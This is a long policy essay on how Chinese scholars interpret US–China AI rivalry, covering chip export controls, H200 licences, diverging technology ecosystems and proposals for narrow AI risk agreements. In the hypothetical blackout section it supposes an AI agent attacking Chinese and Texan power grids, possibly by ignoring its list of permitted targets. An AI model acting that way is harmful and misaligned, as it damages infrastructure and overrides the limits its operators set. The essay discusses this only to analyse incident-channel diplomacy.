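In Trump's first term, Washington restricted particular firms and transactions. Officials were mainly concerned with who might obtain a technology, and the typical measure was putting Huawei on the Entity List. The Biden administration asked what limits a country's AI capability and looked for control points along the whole chain, from chip design and manufacturing to software, memory and model training. Biden's officials called this a "small yard with a high fence", but Cai observes that the set of restricted technologies kept growing.

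In Trump's second term, the US and China are also competing over whose AI the rest of the world uses. Washington wants other countries to adopt American chips, models, applications and standards as a package. Cai adds that the president now has more discretion than under Biden's rule-based system, and that policy has become more "transactional", both commercially and politically.

Cai and Wang Yibo (2026), in *From Technology to Power*, examine this last stage more closely. They argue that earlier presidents saw AI as a tool for American development, while Trump treats it as part of national power and a way to display his own power. A country can now become a "trusted partner" by adopting American AI and obeying US export controls, whatever its political system. The United Arab Emirates is one of their examples. Biden's talk of an alliance of democracies, which Zhao had seen as central to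 American strategy, has largely disappeared. Cai and Wang advise China to keep building its own technology, take a leading part in global AI governance and work with developing countries on technology and standards.

Cai and Wang Yibo also describe a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it had opposed the use of its products in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Cai and Wang read this as Trump putting power ahead of safety. The dispute also suggests that competing with China is not always the US government's first priority, since it was penalising one of the country's leading AI companies.

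In the Guancha interview, Cai says Washington is full of such disagreements and warns against sorting Americans into hawks and doves. Republicans worry that regulating AI too early will give China the lead, while Democrats worry that too little regulation will provoke a public backlash, which would hurt American competitiveness later.

US government departments differ on technology restrictions because they have different jobs. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies think about worst cases and tend to restrict a technology in advance, even when it is commercially valuable. The Commerce Department has to weigh the security risk against the danger that American firms lose markets and Chinese firms replace their products. The Treasury worries about American capital helping China develop sensitive technology, but also about sanctions that damage ordinary business. The State Department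 has to consider whether allies such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea will follow US restrictions.

The companies disagree too. Nvidia wants controls only on the most advanced chips, while Anthropic supports strict ones. Meta favours open-weight models, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that banning Chinese models is a poor way to compete. Start-ups mostly fear rules that only large companies could afford to follow.

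Cai finds that all of these groups agree that China is the most important state competitor in AI, but disagree about how to compete, how far to go and how much to sacrifice. This is a weaker claim than the one in her article with Wang Biye, which treats the United States as a single strategist choosing among methods of war. People can agree that China is the main competitor without agreeing that its growth must be stopped. In Cai's later account, policy at any given time depends a good deal on who won the latest argument in Washington.

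### Containment or national security?

Washington justifies its controls first on military grounds. According to the German broadcaster DW, the United States has barred sales of some Nvidia chips to China since 2022 for fear of strengthening the Chinese military. A Reuters review of public tenders, cited by DW, gives this worry some basis. It found that four Chinese universities had bought servers from the American company Super Micro and that two more, one of them with military links, had tried to. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University said such sales could help China with weapons design, military planning, autonomous weapons and surveillance.

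Official documents also give an economic reason. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued a rule on the H200 titled *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule also covers weaker chips that were already on sale in the United States. In the bureau's announcement, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controls should change with technology "while protecting national security", and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Among other conditions, Chinese buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

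Cai and Wang Biye accept that American export controls were originally meant to protect a military advantage and stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. But they point out that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 ties national security to American leadership in innovation and manufacturing. By that definition, a Chinese company that catches up in a civilian industry is a security problem. The law therefore blurs the distinction between national security and economic competition, on which Washington's defence of the controls depends, and is better evidence for the Fudan reading than the comparison with war.

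If US controls were meant only to limit military use, Washington would look closely at who was buying, leave most consumer products alone and have little interest in what Chinese companies sold to other countries. If they were meant to contain China, Washington would extend them to civilian industries and foreign markets as Chinese companies advanced there.

Some measures clearly point to containment, including the Huawei laptop case and a Commerce Department measure of May 2025, which China Focus describes as a ban on using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world. Keeping American technology away from the Chinese army does not require stopping companies in third countries from using Huawei chips.

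The breadth of the controls on AI chips is weaker evidence of containment. The same chip can train a customer-service chatbot or help to design a weapon, so even a government with only military concerns would have to restrict many civilian sales. The two governments also renewed their science and technology agreement in December 2024, as Cai and Wang Biye mention, which is evidence against a general policy of containment. On balance, the Fudan reading is convincing for advanced chips under Biden, when officials openly wanted a wider gap with China, but less so for American policy towards China as a whole.

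### Explaining the chip approvals

The sales that Washington has approved since December 2025 are harder to explain as containment. When Trump announced the H200 decision, he said Xi Jinping had "responded positively", according to Caixin Global's *Nvidia Welcomes US Nod to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The US government's 25 per cent share was larger than the 15 per cent it had asked for in August 2025 on sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip.

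In November 2026, a committee of the House of Representatives released licensing records for chip exports to China. They show approvals for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers only after they had their licences.

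The licences show what Washington was willing to allow, although approval did not mean the chips were delivered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", and Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China by November. Beijing had also limited imports of the H200 to encourage self-sufficiency, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*.

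The chip licences don't fit well with either containment or a concern only about military use. A government bent on containment would be unlikely to offer China almost 900,000 advanced AI chips, and one worried only about military use would be unlikely to license them to companies that its own defence department links to the Chinese military. Commercial motives and the transactional policy Cai mentions explain the licences better.

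Wu gave the fullest explanation of this kind in *Trump 2.0 and U.S. China Policy* (Wu, 2025), though he was speaking in September 2025, before the H200 decision, about earlier and smaller concessions. He says the Trump team had begun to see that holding back Chinese technology was futile, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its AI model. He says the team also wanted markets in China and elsewhere because sales spread American standards and pay for more research. Kessler's reason for allowing the H200 sales was much the same.

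In an interview published after Trump's announcement, Wu described American strategy as moving from global expansion to "focused offense", aimed particularly at China, and did not conclude that the rivalry was ending. The phrase "focused offense" comes from Fudan's English summary, *We are witnessing another turning point in China-U.S. relations* (An, 2026).

Cai's recent texts do not deal with the H200 sales directly. She told Guancha that Trump's cancellation of some of Biden's AI orders did not relax the competition, and she might well say the same about the chips. Cai and Wang Yibo cite stricter investment screening and new Entity List entries as signs that Trump has not softened towards China, but they leave out the January rule. They also argue that exporting complete AI systems to third countries, mainly developing ones, makes users there dependent on American technology. One could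 extend this argument to China and call the H200 sales containment by other means, but then both banning and selling chips would count as containment, and no American decision could count against the theory.

Wu's account is easier to check because he predicted that any loosening would be limited and that the administration would remain divided over it. So far he has been about right. Washington has approved only a quarter of the chips that companies asked for.

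## The view that two separate AI systems are forming

Feng Shuai of SIIS looks at the effects of American restrictions and China's response to them, whereas the dispute over containment is about Washington's aims. He describes the two countries as forming "parallel technology ecosystems" in *Global AI Governance Is Being Disrupted by Rapid Technological Iteration* (Feng, 2026), the Fudan AI centre's summary of his remarks to the 2026 Shanghai Forum.

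In Feng's account, both governments contribute to the split. Washington uses export controls and the Entity List to blockade Chinese companies. China responds by speeding up work on its own chips and adapting Chinese models to run on them. Developers have written most AI software with tools made for Nvidia's chips, so engineers moving a model to Huawei's Ascend chips have to rewrite and retest much of the code that does the heavy arithmetic. This work is one reason why Wang Jisi's "two-way decoupling" would be hard to reverse.

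Feng thinks three things are disrupting the governance of AI at once. First, the technology is changing quickly, as AI agents move from screens into robots, cars and healthcare. Second, armies have put language models into command systems, shortened the time between finding a target and striking it, and tried out drone swarms and robotic dogs in combat. Third, China and the United States are competing over chips, equipment, investment and supply chains. Meanwhile, China, the United States and the European Union (EU) are each developing their own rules without "substantive convergence", and the United Nations is moving slowly.

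Different rules are weaker evidence than different chips that separate AI systems are forming. The EU regulates AI quite differently from the United States, yet European companies rely heavily on American models and chips. China and the United States could also write different rules for the same technology.

Feng and Zhang Tianyu discuss the rules at more length in an article for the first issue of *Global AI Innovative Governance*, a serial that Fudan's AI centre, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), launched in June. They argue that no country can govern AI alone, because AI crosses borders, so governments have to coordinate, and is so technical that they also need expert bodies to write standards. The article therefore covers the UN and groupings of states such as the G20, as well as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and similar bodies. A joint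 committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission has published 23 AI standards since 2017, on matters such as testing, data management and security. Feng and Zhang Tianyu call technical standards a "common language" and see international organisations as links between separate national systems.

This is less bleak than Feng's conference remarks, because engineers who use different chips can still test their models in the same way. But most of the article's evidence records activity, such as standards published, countries signed up and teachers trained. It doesn't show whether Beijing or Washington has changed its own rules as a result.

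### Lu Chuanying on two paths to general intelligence

Lu Chuanying worked with Feng on a 2023 SIIS report about international AI rules before moving to Tongji University. Lu agrees that the two countries are developing AI differently but does not think they are opposites. He compares them in a chapter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could learn and reason across many fields. The chapter appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

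| | United States: "model-centric path" | China: "general-purpose infrastructure path" |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep making the best models more capable, with AGI as the final goal | Spread AI through industry and public administration, and build general capability into the economy |
| Role of the state | Sets strategy, funds basic research and regulates safety, while a few large companies do most of the work | Coordinates computing networks, data and government departments, and opens up places to use AI |
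| Strengths | Fast breakthroughs and influence abroad | Stability and control |
| Risks | Heavy reliance on one technical route, with little room to change course | High coordination costs and no way to predict when breakthroughs will come |

Lu thinks neither path is better. Nobody knows which technical route leads to AGI, when anyone will reach it or what it will do to society. If governments leave the choice to the market, companies may all put their money into the same route. Each country has to keep exploring despite this uncertainty, and each does so through the institutions it already has. Lu therefore also rejects the usual contrast between a state-led China and a market-led America. At the Shanghai Forum, Lu added that the two paths might converge at some stage, as both countries try to combine more capable models with wider use.

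There is already some evidence for this. In November 2025 the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission, which brings frontier models into government research on energy, materials and the life sciences. With it, Washington took on some of the coordinating work that Lu associates with Beijing. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI compete to build the most capable models and are hard to fit into an "infrastructure path".

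Lu makes the American path look more like government policy than it is. He describes Stargate, a huge data-centre project, as the cornerstone of a January 2025 executive order. But Biden signed that order a week before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, and the project is a private venture. So part of the difference Lu finds between the two national strategies is a difference between American companies and the Chinese state.

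Lu also told the forum that timelines for AGI were generally too optimistic. He objects that companies and engineers have mostly defined AGI themselves, without an academic consensus. A company that sets its own definition can choose one that is easy to meet, and a firm raising money for data centres has an interest in predicting an early date. In the Tsinghua chapter he also mentions a technical reason for doubt, which is that Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, two of the best-known AI researchers, disagree over whether large models can lead to AGI. Lu warned that if companies kept pouring money into chips without major breakthroughs, they would create serious long-term problems.

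The point about definitions still holds, but the worry about milestones already looks dated. By December 2026, AI models had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and AI agents were often completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These results make a general charge of over-optimism hard to sustain, though people who define AGI differently will still give different dates for its arrival.

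### How far Fudan scholars think the split goes

In *Triadic Contest*, Cai Cuihong (2026) adds the EU as a third power. She compares an American model that puts innovation first and leaves much to companies, an EU model based on rules and individual rights, and a Chinese model in which the state guides development and protects its sovereignty over data. She examines how the three compete in technology, rules and standards, markets in developing countries, and military AI.

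Cai argues that competition first leads each power to seek control of its own chips, data and models. Their systems then become harder to connect, and their rules diverge. Companies and governments pay for the same things two or three times over, and the powers find it harder to manage shared dangers. Developing countries, which had little say in any of this, eventually bear much of the damage.

On technology, Cai goes further than Feng and writes of two "mutually exclusive" sets of products. One consists of Nvidia chips, Amazon and Microsoft cloud services, and models from OpenAI and Meta. The other consists of Huawei's Ascend chips, Alibaba's cloud and Baidu's ERNIE models. She sees similar divisions in data, investment and research. However, she wrongly cites the CLOUD Act as an example of American data restrictions. The act deals with investigators' access to data that American companies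 hold abroad, while a separate Justice Department rule restricts data transfers to "countries of concern".

"Mutually exclusive" is also too strong for Cai's own evidence. The African Union combines ethical guidelines inspired by the EU with digital infrastructure built by Chinese companies. Brazil and Indonesia, she writes, are mixing Chinese infrastructure, American cloud services and European-style privacy rights. Her account has three sets of rules but only two sets of chips and models, since she describes the EU as dependent on American technology for its most ambitious AI projects.

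Her conclusion is more moderate. She expects a long "managed contest" rather than a "Cold War-style bifurcation", with the three powers continuing to compete and keeping their own technology within a few agreed limits. She thinks the three models of governance can coexist but probably will not converge.

Yao Xu led a larger study, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, which the Fudan AI centre published in July 2026 for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Yao and a team of 12 describe a technology bloc around the United States that is only "selectively decoupled" from China. They find that Washington and its allies have removed Chinese suppliers from some of their supply chains and research projects, while commercial interests work against decoupling.

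The study's comparison of the United States and China is fairly balanced. The team cites Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, which put the best American models only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese ones in March 2026. That figure compares test scores and doesn't show how many months China is behind. The team thinks China is better at using AI in industry, helped by its large manufacturing sector. It thinks the United States is ahead in chip design and cloud services, but sees the American power grid as a limit on new data centres.

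The team first presents the repeated changes to the rules on Nvidia's H200 chip as an attempt to limit China's computing power precisely. It then attributes the relaxation of those rules to company lobbying and warns that security officials could reverse it. The second explanation fits the licensing record better and suggests a different cause of separation from the one Feng gives. A Chinese company that doesn't know whether it will be allowed to buy American chips next year has good reason to adapt its models to Chinese chips now, even while sales are legal.

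Yao's team is most worried about countries that have to choose a supplier. Once a country has built its data systems and rules around one set of products, switching to another becomes expensive. The Malaysian company Skyvast Cloud, for instance, runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models. If companies in other countries do the same, the split will spread well beyond China and the United States.

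To show how rules can divide technology, the team cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC that about 70 per cent of multinational companies will need separate AI systems in different jurisdictions by 2028. But IDC attributes this to differences in regulation, which also exist between the EU and the United States, so the forecast is weak evidence of a division into two camps. The team also finds that governments and companies broadly agree on some basics, including how to classify risks and evaluate models, but disagree more about control of technology, the movement of data across borders and the security of supply chains.

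The American specialist Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that China was pursuing a "full-stack approach" to building a complete system of its own, starting with chips and computing infrastructure. The Brookings Institution published the testimony as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026). His testimony supports Feng's description of China's aims, though a country can build a full set of products and still trade in them.

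### SIIS's exchanges with American institutions

Although its scholars describe US and Chinese technologies as separating, SIIS has kept up its contacts with Americans. On 27 April 2025, two weeks before the two governments agreed to cut tariffs, it held a Track II dialogue with Carnegie China in Shanghai. Track II talks are between experts who do not officially represent their governments. According to SIIS (2025), the participants discussed US–China relations, China's policy towards its region, and economic and technological competition.

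Very little of the discussion became public. Chen Dongxiao, the president of SIIS, hoped for "more concrete results", and Evan Feigenbaum of the Carnegie Endowment spoke about how other countries were coping with a fragmented world. SIIS did not name the other speakers or report any findings in its notice. The two institutions were still willing to discuss technology in a bad month for relations, but we can't tell from the meeting whether the Americans accepted the idea of parallel systems.

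The "Shanghai Nanjing Plus" programme is more open and more educational. SIIS runs it with the joint centre of Nanjing University and Johns Hopkins University in Nanjing, and it brings American professors, postgraduates, think-tank researchers and journalists to China. One group visited SIIS on 11 October 2025, two days after Beijing announced much wider controls on rare earths, for a round table on technological innovation that Feng moderated. SIIS's *"Shanghai Nanjing Plus" 2025* (2025) lists Cai and Wu Chunsi, who directs American studies at SIIS, among the five expert speakers. The visitors asked about the chip industry, AI governance and relations with Europe, but SIIS did not publish the answers. It gave more space to the keynote by Yang Jiemian, a senior SIIS scholar, who recalled crossing the United States by Greyhound bus in the 1980s.

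The record of an earlier round, apparently in 2024, contains a clearer argument. In Sixth Tone's *Experts Push for Joint US-China Action on Climate and AI*, Wang Tianchan of SIIS says that both countries have an interest in AI safety and that their strengths complement each other. He says the United States has data and advanced algorithms, while China has experience with commercial uses. Feng could accept the shared interest in safety, but the idea of complementary strengths is harder to reconcile with parallel systems because it assumes that each country can still use the other's strengths.

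### What still connects the two countries

Open-weight models are the clearest case of one country using the other's strengths. American start-ups already build on Chinese models. In a 2026 article for *Foreign Policy*, summarised by the Chinese news site Huanqiu, Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had become the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for more than half of the world's open-model downloads by March 2026. Price is a large part of the appeal, since Kimi cost six to eight times less than the leading American models. The OpenRouter ranking and the download share do not cover all AI use, because many people use American models directly through the companies' own apps.

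An open-weight model also creates less dependence than a chip does. A company in California can run Qwen on Nvidia chips in its own data centre, and Alibaba cannot switch it off. The two countries could therefore keep sharing models even if their chip industries separated. However, Demarais treats the popularity of Chinese models as a sign that China is building a different kind of AI ecosystem, so her figures partly support Feng and partly count against him.

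American companies keep their best models closed, and access to them is becoming more contentious. Yilun Zhang of the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the dispute in *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI* (Zhang, 2026). Anthropic had reportedly experimented with ways to identify people in China using its coding assistant, Claude Code. It also accused several Chinese developers of "distillation", or training a model on a stronger model's answers. If the accusation is right, some Chinese developers were still learning from American models, and Anthropic was trying to stop them.

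Research ties look strong in co-authorship data. The International Finance Forum, based in Beijing, analysed about 2.4 million journal articles on AI for a report on AI competitiveness (2025). Among papers whose first author was in the United States, China was the most important source of foreign co-authors, and the same was true of France and Germany. However, the forum left out conference papers on the grounds that most came from ordinary conferences. Much of the leading work in AI first appears at conferences, so the result reflects academic research in general more than work on frontier models. The analysis also covers papers written before the chip controls and can't show whether scholars now work together less than before.

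Both countries also still depend on shared supply chains. Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), calls the calmer relations of 2026 a "tactical truce". In 2025 each government had threatened export controls that would have paralysed global supply chains, and each learned how much the other could still hurt it. Marina Zhang (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, writes that neither country can cut itself off completely without heavy costs to both.

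Feng's description therefore fits chips better than it fits models or research. Even in chips the separation is incomplete, because Chinese plants still need foreign machines and American manufacturers still need Chinese rare earths. These ties are not very secure, though, because each government will spend more to end such a dependency the more often the other uses it as a threat.

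## The case for limited agreements on AI risk

The scholars who see Chinese and American technology separating still want the two governments to reach limited agreements on AI risk. A failing AI system, a criminal with a capable model or a false alarm in a military headquarters can harm either country, regardless of who made the chips. Between May and August 2026, while the governments were arranging to restart official AI talks, Zhao Minghao and Cai Cuihong of Fudan and Qi Haotian of Peking University each published a proposal. None of the three expects a general treaty or asks either country to stop competing.

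Such modest aims are common among Chinese specialists. The AI Safety in China newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* surveys their comments around President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, including those of Cai and Tsinghua University's Xiao Qian. Xiao called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and wanted both governments to stick to narrow subjects where they clearly share a risk.

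### Keeping research, business and military uses apart

Zhao's proposal, made at the Shanghai Forum, is the broadest and shortest of the three. *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition* (Zhao, 2026) sorts AI activity into foundational research, commercial applications and sensitive military uses. Zhao wants dialogue to be gradual, pragmatic and "modular", which presumably means that officials would take up one subject at a time instead of bargaining over a single package. The advantage is that a dispute over one subject, such as Nvidia's sales, wouldn't have to stop talks on another, such as dangerous viruses.

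Zhao names two subjects for renewed government talks. One is AI in nuclear command and control, the people, computers and communications through which a leader learns of an attack and orders a response. The other is biosecurity, the prevention of accidental or deliberate releases of dangerous organisms. A capable AI model might help someone with little training make such an organism. Zhao also wants the two countries to supply more AI-related public goods to developing countries, though he doesn't list any.

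Nuclear command is an odd place to begin a gradual programme, because it is among the most closely guarded secrets of both governments. Basic research would be easier. Zhao may have put nuclear command first because of the danger, and there is a precedent, since the two presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The three domains also overlap. A university biologist, a drug company and a weapons laboratory can all use the same protein-design model, so Zhao's scheme works better for sorting uses of AI than the technology itself. Biosecurity belongs in all three domains, so before officials could discuss it, each government would have to decide whether its scientists, trade officials or generals were in charge.

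Zhao thinks American policy has moved from managing risk to speeding up innovation in general, but he doesn't say how that would affect the talks. The Fudan AI centre published his remarks as a three-paragraph abstract. It mentions a "potential" second Trump administration more than a year after that administration took office, so some of the material is probably older than the forum.

### Subjects that don't require opening the laboratory

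In her August interview with Guancha, Cai said that suitable subjects for an agreement are generally risks that cross borders, that no country can deal with alone, and that can be addressed without either side opening up its most sensitive technology. She warned against high expectations, then discussed four areas she thought worth considering.

Cai began with strategic security. Armies increasingly use AI for intelligence analysis, early warning, target identification and decision-making, so a commander can mistake a model's error for fact. She considers preventing such miscalculation the most urgent task, and she wants both governments to reaffirm that humans must decide on any use of nuclear weapons.

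She gives the most examples for her second area, risk governance. The two countries could look for common ways to test frontier models without involving company secrets. Testers would check a model for software vulnerabilities and malicious code, and test whether it makes biological or chemical weapons easier to produce and whether AI agents depart from people's aims while carrying out a task. The governments could also notify each other of serious model accidents and technical failures, and discuss rules of behaviour, such as not using AI to attack hospitals, power grids or nuclear facilities. And they could make their labels and digital watermarks for AI-generated content compatible, so that software in one country would recognise a fake video made in the other.

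The third area is public goods, by which Cai means public health, climate and early warning of disasters. She thinks the value of cooperation is easiest to explain to ordinary people in this area. The last area is global governance, where China and the United States could support developing countries in UN discussions and help them obtain computing power and data.

Cai leaves out core model capability, training data, advanced chips and military uses, none of which she expects to become a focus of cooperation soon. She also rules out sharing sensitive biological data, though she would accept joint standards for judging which biological capabilities are dangerous. Excluding military uses seems to contradict her wish to prevent military miscalculation. She probably means that the two militaries could discuss limits on how they use AI without sharing the systems.

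The requirement to protect sensitive technology largely determines which areas are suitable for cooperation. AI-assisted cyberattacks cross borders and no government can stop them alone, but a joint defence would require each country to reveal the weak points in its own networks, so cooperation would be limited to notification. Cooperation on disaster warning would reveal little, but it is useful rather than necessary because a large country can forecast its own floods.

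Helping developing countries is the least convincing of the four areas. American and Chinese companies already compete for the same customers there, so training officials in Africa or Southeast Asia is partly a way to win those customers.

In *Shared safety responsibility*, a China Daily column published three months before the interview, Cai (2026) called for cooperation that was reciprocal, bounded and open to other countries. She wrote that China could support common formats for evaluating models, a shared vocabulary of risk and exchanges on testing methods, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But she opposed treating one country's test results as an international standard, and she ruled out "intrusive audits" of training data, core engineering parameters or model weights, the trained numbers that make a model work.

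Cai would therefore have the two countries share their testing methods but not their results. For example, American and Chinese laboratories might agree on a set of questions to test whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus. Each laboratory would then put the questions to its own models and keep the scores private.

### Winning the race and losing security

Cai observes that when either country seeks safety through a technological lead, it may make both less safe. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) develops this argument in much more detail for military AI. It considers battlefield tactics, larger operations and nuclear strategy in turn, and finds that the danger grows at each level.

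Both militaries already use AI widely in battlefield weapons and support systems to process intelligence faster and shorten the time between seeing a target and hitting it. Mistakes at this level are fairly contained, though they can still escalate. For a whole theatre of war, commanders want AI to combine intelligence from many sources and assign firepower across the army, navy and air force. Fighting could then move too quickly for them to control, or the system's speed might "seduce" them into acting.

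A country deters a nuclear attack by being able to hit back, which it can do only if some of its weapons survive. AI could help the stronger country find the weaker one's hidden weapons, and so tempt it to destroy them. The weaker country, fearing this, might feel that it had to use its weapons before they were destroyed. Either the temptation or the fear damages strategic stability, a condition in which neither nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first or to build up arms rapidly.

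An American lead in finding Chinese missiles would give Beijing more reason to fire early in a crisis, so it would not simply make Americans safer. If China responded by rushing its own systems into service, the two countries would, in Qi's words, "win the race but lose security", because both militaries would have better technology but less time to think.

International relations scholars have long described a similar problem, the "security dilemma", in which two states that want only to keep what they have can still frighten each other by arming for defence. Qi thinks military AI is worse because China and the United States both hope it will change the balance in their favour. If he is right, reassurance has a limited effect, because neither government can convincingly promise that it wants no advantage while it is spending heavily to get one.

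A shared danger does not remove suspicion either. Qi writes that recognising common risks is not enough to stop a cycle in which each side's moves provoke the other's. American and Chinese generals can all fear an accident with an autonomous weapon and want a slower race, but still want the other country to slow down first because they believe it would exploit any restraint.

Qi also sees a gap in the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which he treats as a foundation for later work (and misdates to December). Armed forces are building AI into many parts of their surveillance, warning and advisory systems. A rule about who gives the final order does not cover a model that sorts radar data before that order, so a president could keep full formal control and still act on a machine's error.

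The article also appeared in the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, with one extra sentence calling for "no first use" pledges on nuclear weapons. China has had such a pledge since 1964 and the United States has never made one, so the proposal would require much more of Washington. The sentence is missing from the version on China-US Focus, which has more American readers.

Qi's worries go back at least to 2021, when he wrote that "smart" warfare could upset relations between the two militaries. AI might work well and leave too little time for diplomacy, or it might work badly and mistake a bluff for an attack. He already mentioned then that a third party could tamper with an algorithm and set two major powers against each other. He proposed broader remedies at the time, including exchanging military AI strategies, limiting AI weapons in sensitive areas and banning attacks on the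 networks that control nuclear forces, although he admitted that such steps were hardly feasible yet. In 2026 he still wanted codes of conduct and UN rules, but his most detailed proposal was for a way to pass on a few facts quickly.

### An incident channel with one task

Qi's model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up during the Cold War. He wants China and the United States to consider an incident channel, an agreed line through which the two governments would tell each other about AI accidents or anomalies. He would keep its task narrow. Officials using it would not try to solve the crisis or settle who was to blame. They would try to establish whether a dangerous anomaly is:

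- real, and not a sensor fault or a rumour;
- local, or present in several places;
- degraded, which seems to mean that a system is working badly;
- spoofed, meaning that somebody has faked the signs of an attack or of its origin;
- spreading.

Qi doesn't define these terms, so the explanations here use their ordinary meanings. Officials would need to define them, because an American engineer might call a system "degraded" when it has slowed down, while a Chinese counterpart might use the word only after an attack.

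Qi then suggests a minimal template for what the governments could exchange quickly: the time window, the affected sector, each side's preliminary confidence in attribution (who or what caused the incident), any signs of spoofing, and the steps taken to contain the spread. The template leaves out the evidence for the attribution, as well as computer logs, code and the name of the model.

In a chapter of the Tsinghua collection, Xiao Qian explains why even limited agreements might help. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack, and so may treat a failure as a hostile act.

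### A hypothetical blackout

In a hypothetical incident, the control software of a power company in eastern China begins to receive false commands at 1.40 a.m. Beijing time, and part of a port city loses power. A nearby naval base switches to its own generators. Chinese engineers trace the commands to an AI agent running on rented servers in the United States. The Chinese government opens the channel at 2.30, and the US government replies at 3.15.

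| Item in Qi's template | China sends | The United States sends |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | False commands began at 1.40 and are continuing | The agent became active at 1.35, and the server company shut it down at 3.10 |
| Affected sector | Electricity supply in one city | Electricity: a power company in Texas has received similar commands |
| Confidence in attribution | High that the commands came through American servers, low about who controls the agent | Medium that the agent belongs to a private security-testing firm, low about who aimed it at China |
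| Signs of spoofing | The agent used login details that seem to belong to another company | Somebody in a third country used the testing firm's password the day before |
| Containment | The power company has disconnected the affected network | The firm's account is closed, and the server company is searching for copies |

Officials could answer some of Qi's questions with these two messages. The anomaly is real, because engineers in both countries saw the same agent at matching times. It isn't local, because there is a second target in Texas. It has probably stopped spreading, though copies of the agent may exist elsewhere. Nobody can yet say whether the agent malfunctioned and ignored its list of permitted targets or worked correctly for someone who had stolen the firm's password.

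Beijing would still be unable to rule out that an American intelligence agency was using the testing firm as cover. Washington would still not know how serious the blackout was, or whether the Chinese navy had gone on alert. Neither message mentions the naval base that makes the incident dangerous.

China could check one American statement, that the server company shut the agent down, by seeing whether the false commands stopped at 3.10. This would reassure Beijing only partly, because someone who had ordered the attack could also have ended it and written the same message. Qi therefore has good reason to keep blame out of the channel. The exchange would still be worthwhile, because a Chinese admiral who learns before dawn that a company in Texas has the same problem has less reason to see the blackout as the start of an attack on the base.

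### Agreements that nobody can inspect

The proposals differ in how much they ask each government to reveal, but all three are thin on checking.

| Proposal | Subject | What is shared | What is protected | How compliance could be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao: separate modules | AI in nuclear command, biosecurity, public goods for developing countries | Views and policies, in government talks | Not stated, though his category of "sensitive" military uses implies limits | He gives no method |
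| Cai: suitable subjects | Strategic security, risk governance, public goods, global governance | Testing methods, risk terms, notices of incidents | Model weights, training data, core engineering, advanced chips, sensitive biological data | Common formats would make published results comparable, but she rejects intrusive audits |
| Qi: incident channel | AI accidents and anomalies with military consequences | Time, sector, confidence, signs of spoofing, containment | Evidence, logs and code, which the template leaves out | Each side could compare the other's notice with what its own engineers saw |

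Because missiles are large, governments could verify parts of Cold War arms control by photographing silos from satellites and sending inspectors to count launchers. Satellites cannot photograph software on a military network, and its owners can change it minutes after an inspector leaves. Even if Beijing and Washington both promised to keep AI out of nuclear decisions, neither could check whether the other had kept its promise.

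Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua contributor to the volume by Xiao and colleagues, is franker about this than Zhao or Cai. He writes that verification problems and a persistent lack of trust complicate any talks on AI and nuclear weapons. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, and instead proposes dividing nuclear systems and possible conflicts into separate steps, identifying the risks at each step, and agreeing on red lines. This would make it clearer what counts as a violation, but would not make violations easier to detect.

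Cai's refusal of audits rules out the most direct way of checking a model. A violation of her proposed rule against attacking hospitals and power grids would become visible only after the attack, and the victim would then have to show who was responsible. Her Fudan colleague Jiang Tianjiao reports in a policy brief on emerging technologies (Jiang, 2026) that Chinese strategists see attribution as a central difficulty with cyberattacks. Uncertainty about the attacker can lead to miscalculation and escalation in a crisis. Jiang adds that China and the United States trust each other very little on cybersecurity, so each would probably doubt the other's denials.

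Some American specialists would drop the comparison with arms control. At a Brookings Institution event in October 2026, James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was the wrong framework for now. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), his reasons were that the two countries see the risks differently and that negotiators lack the data they would need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

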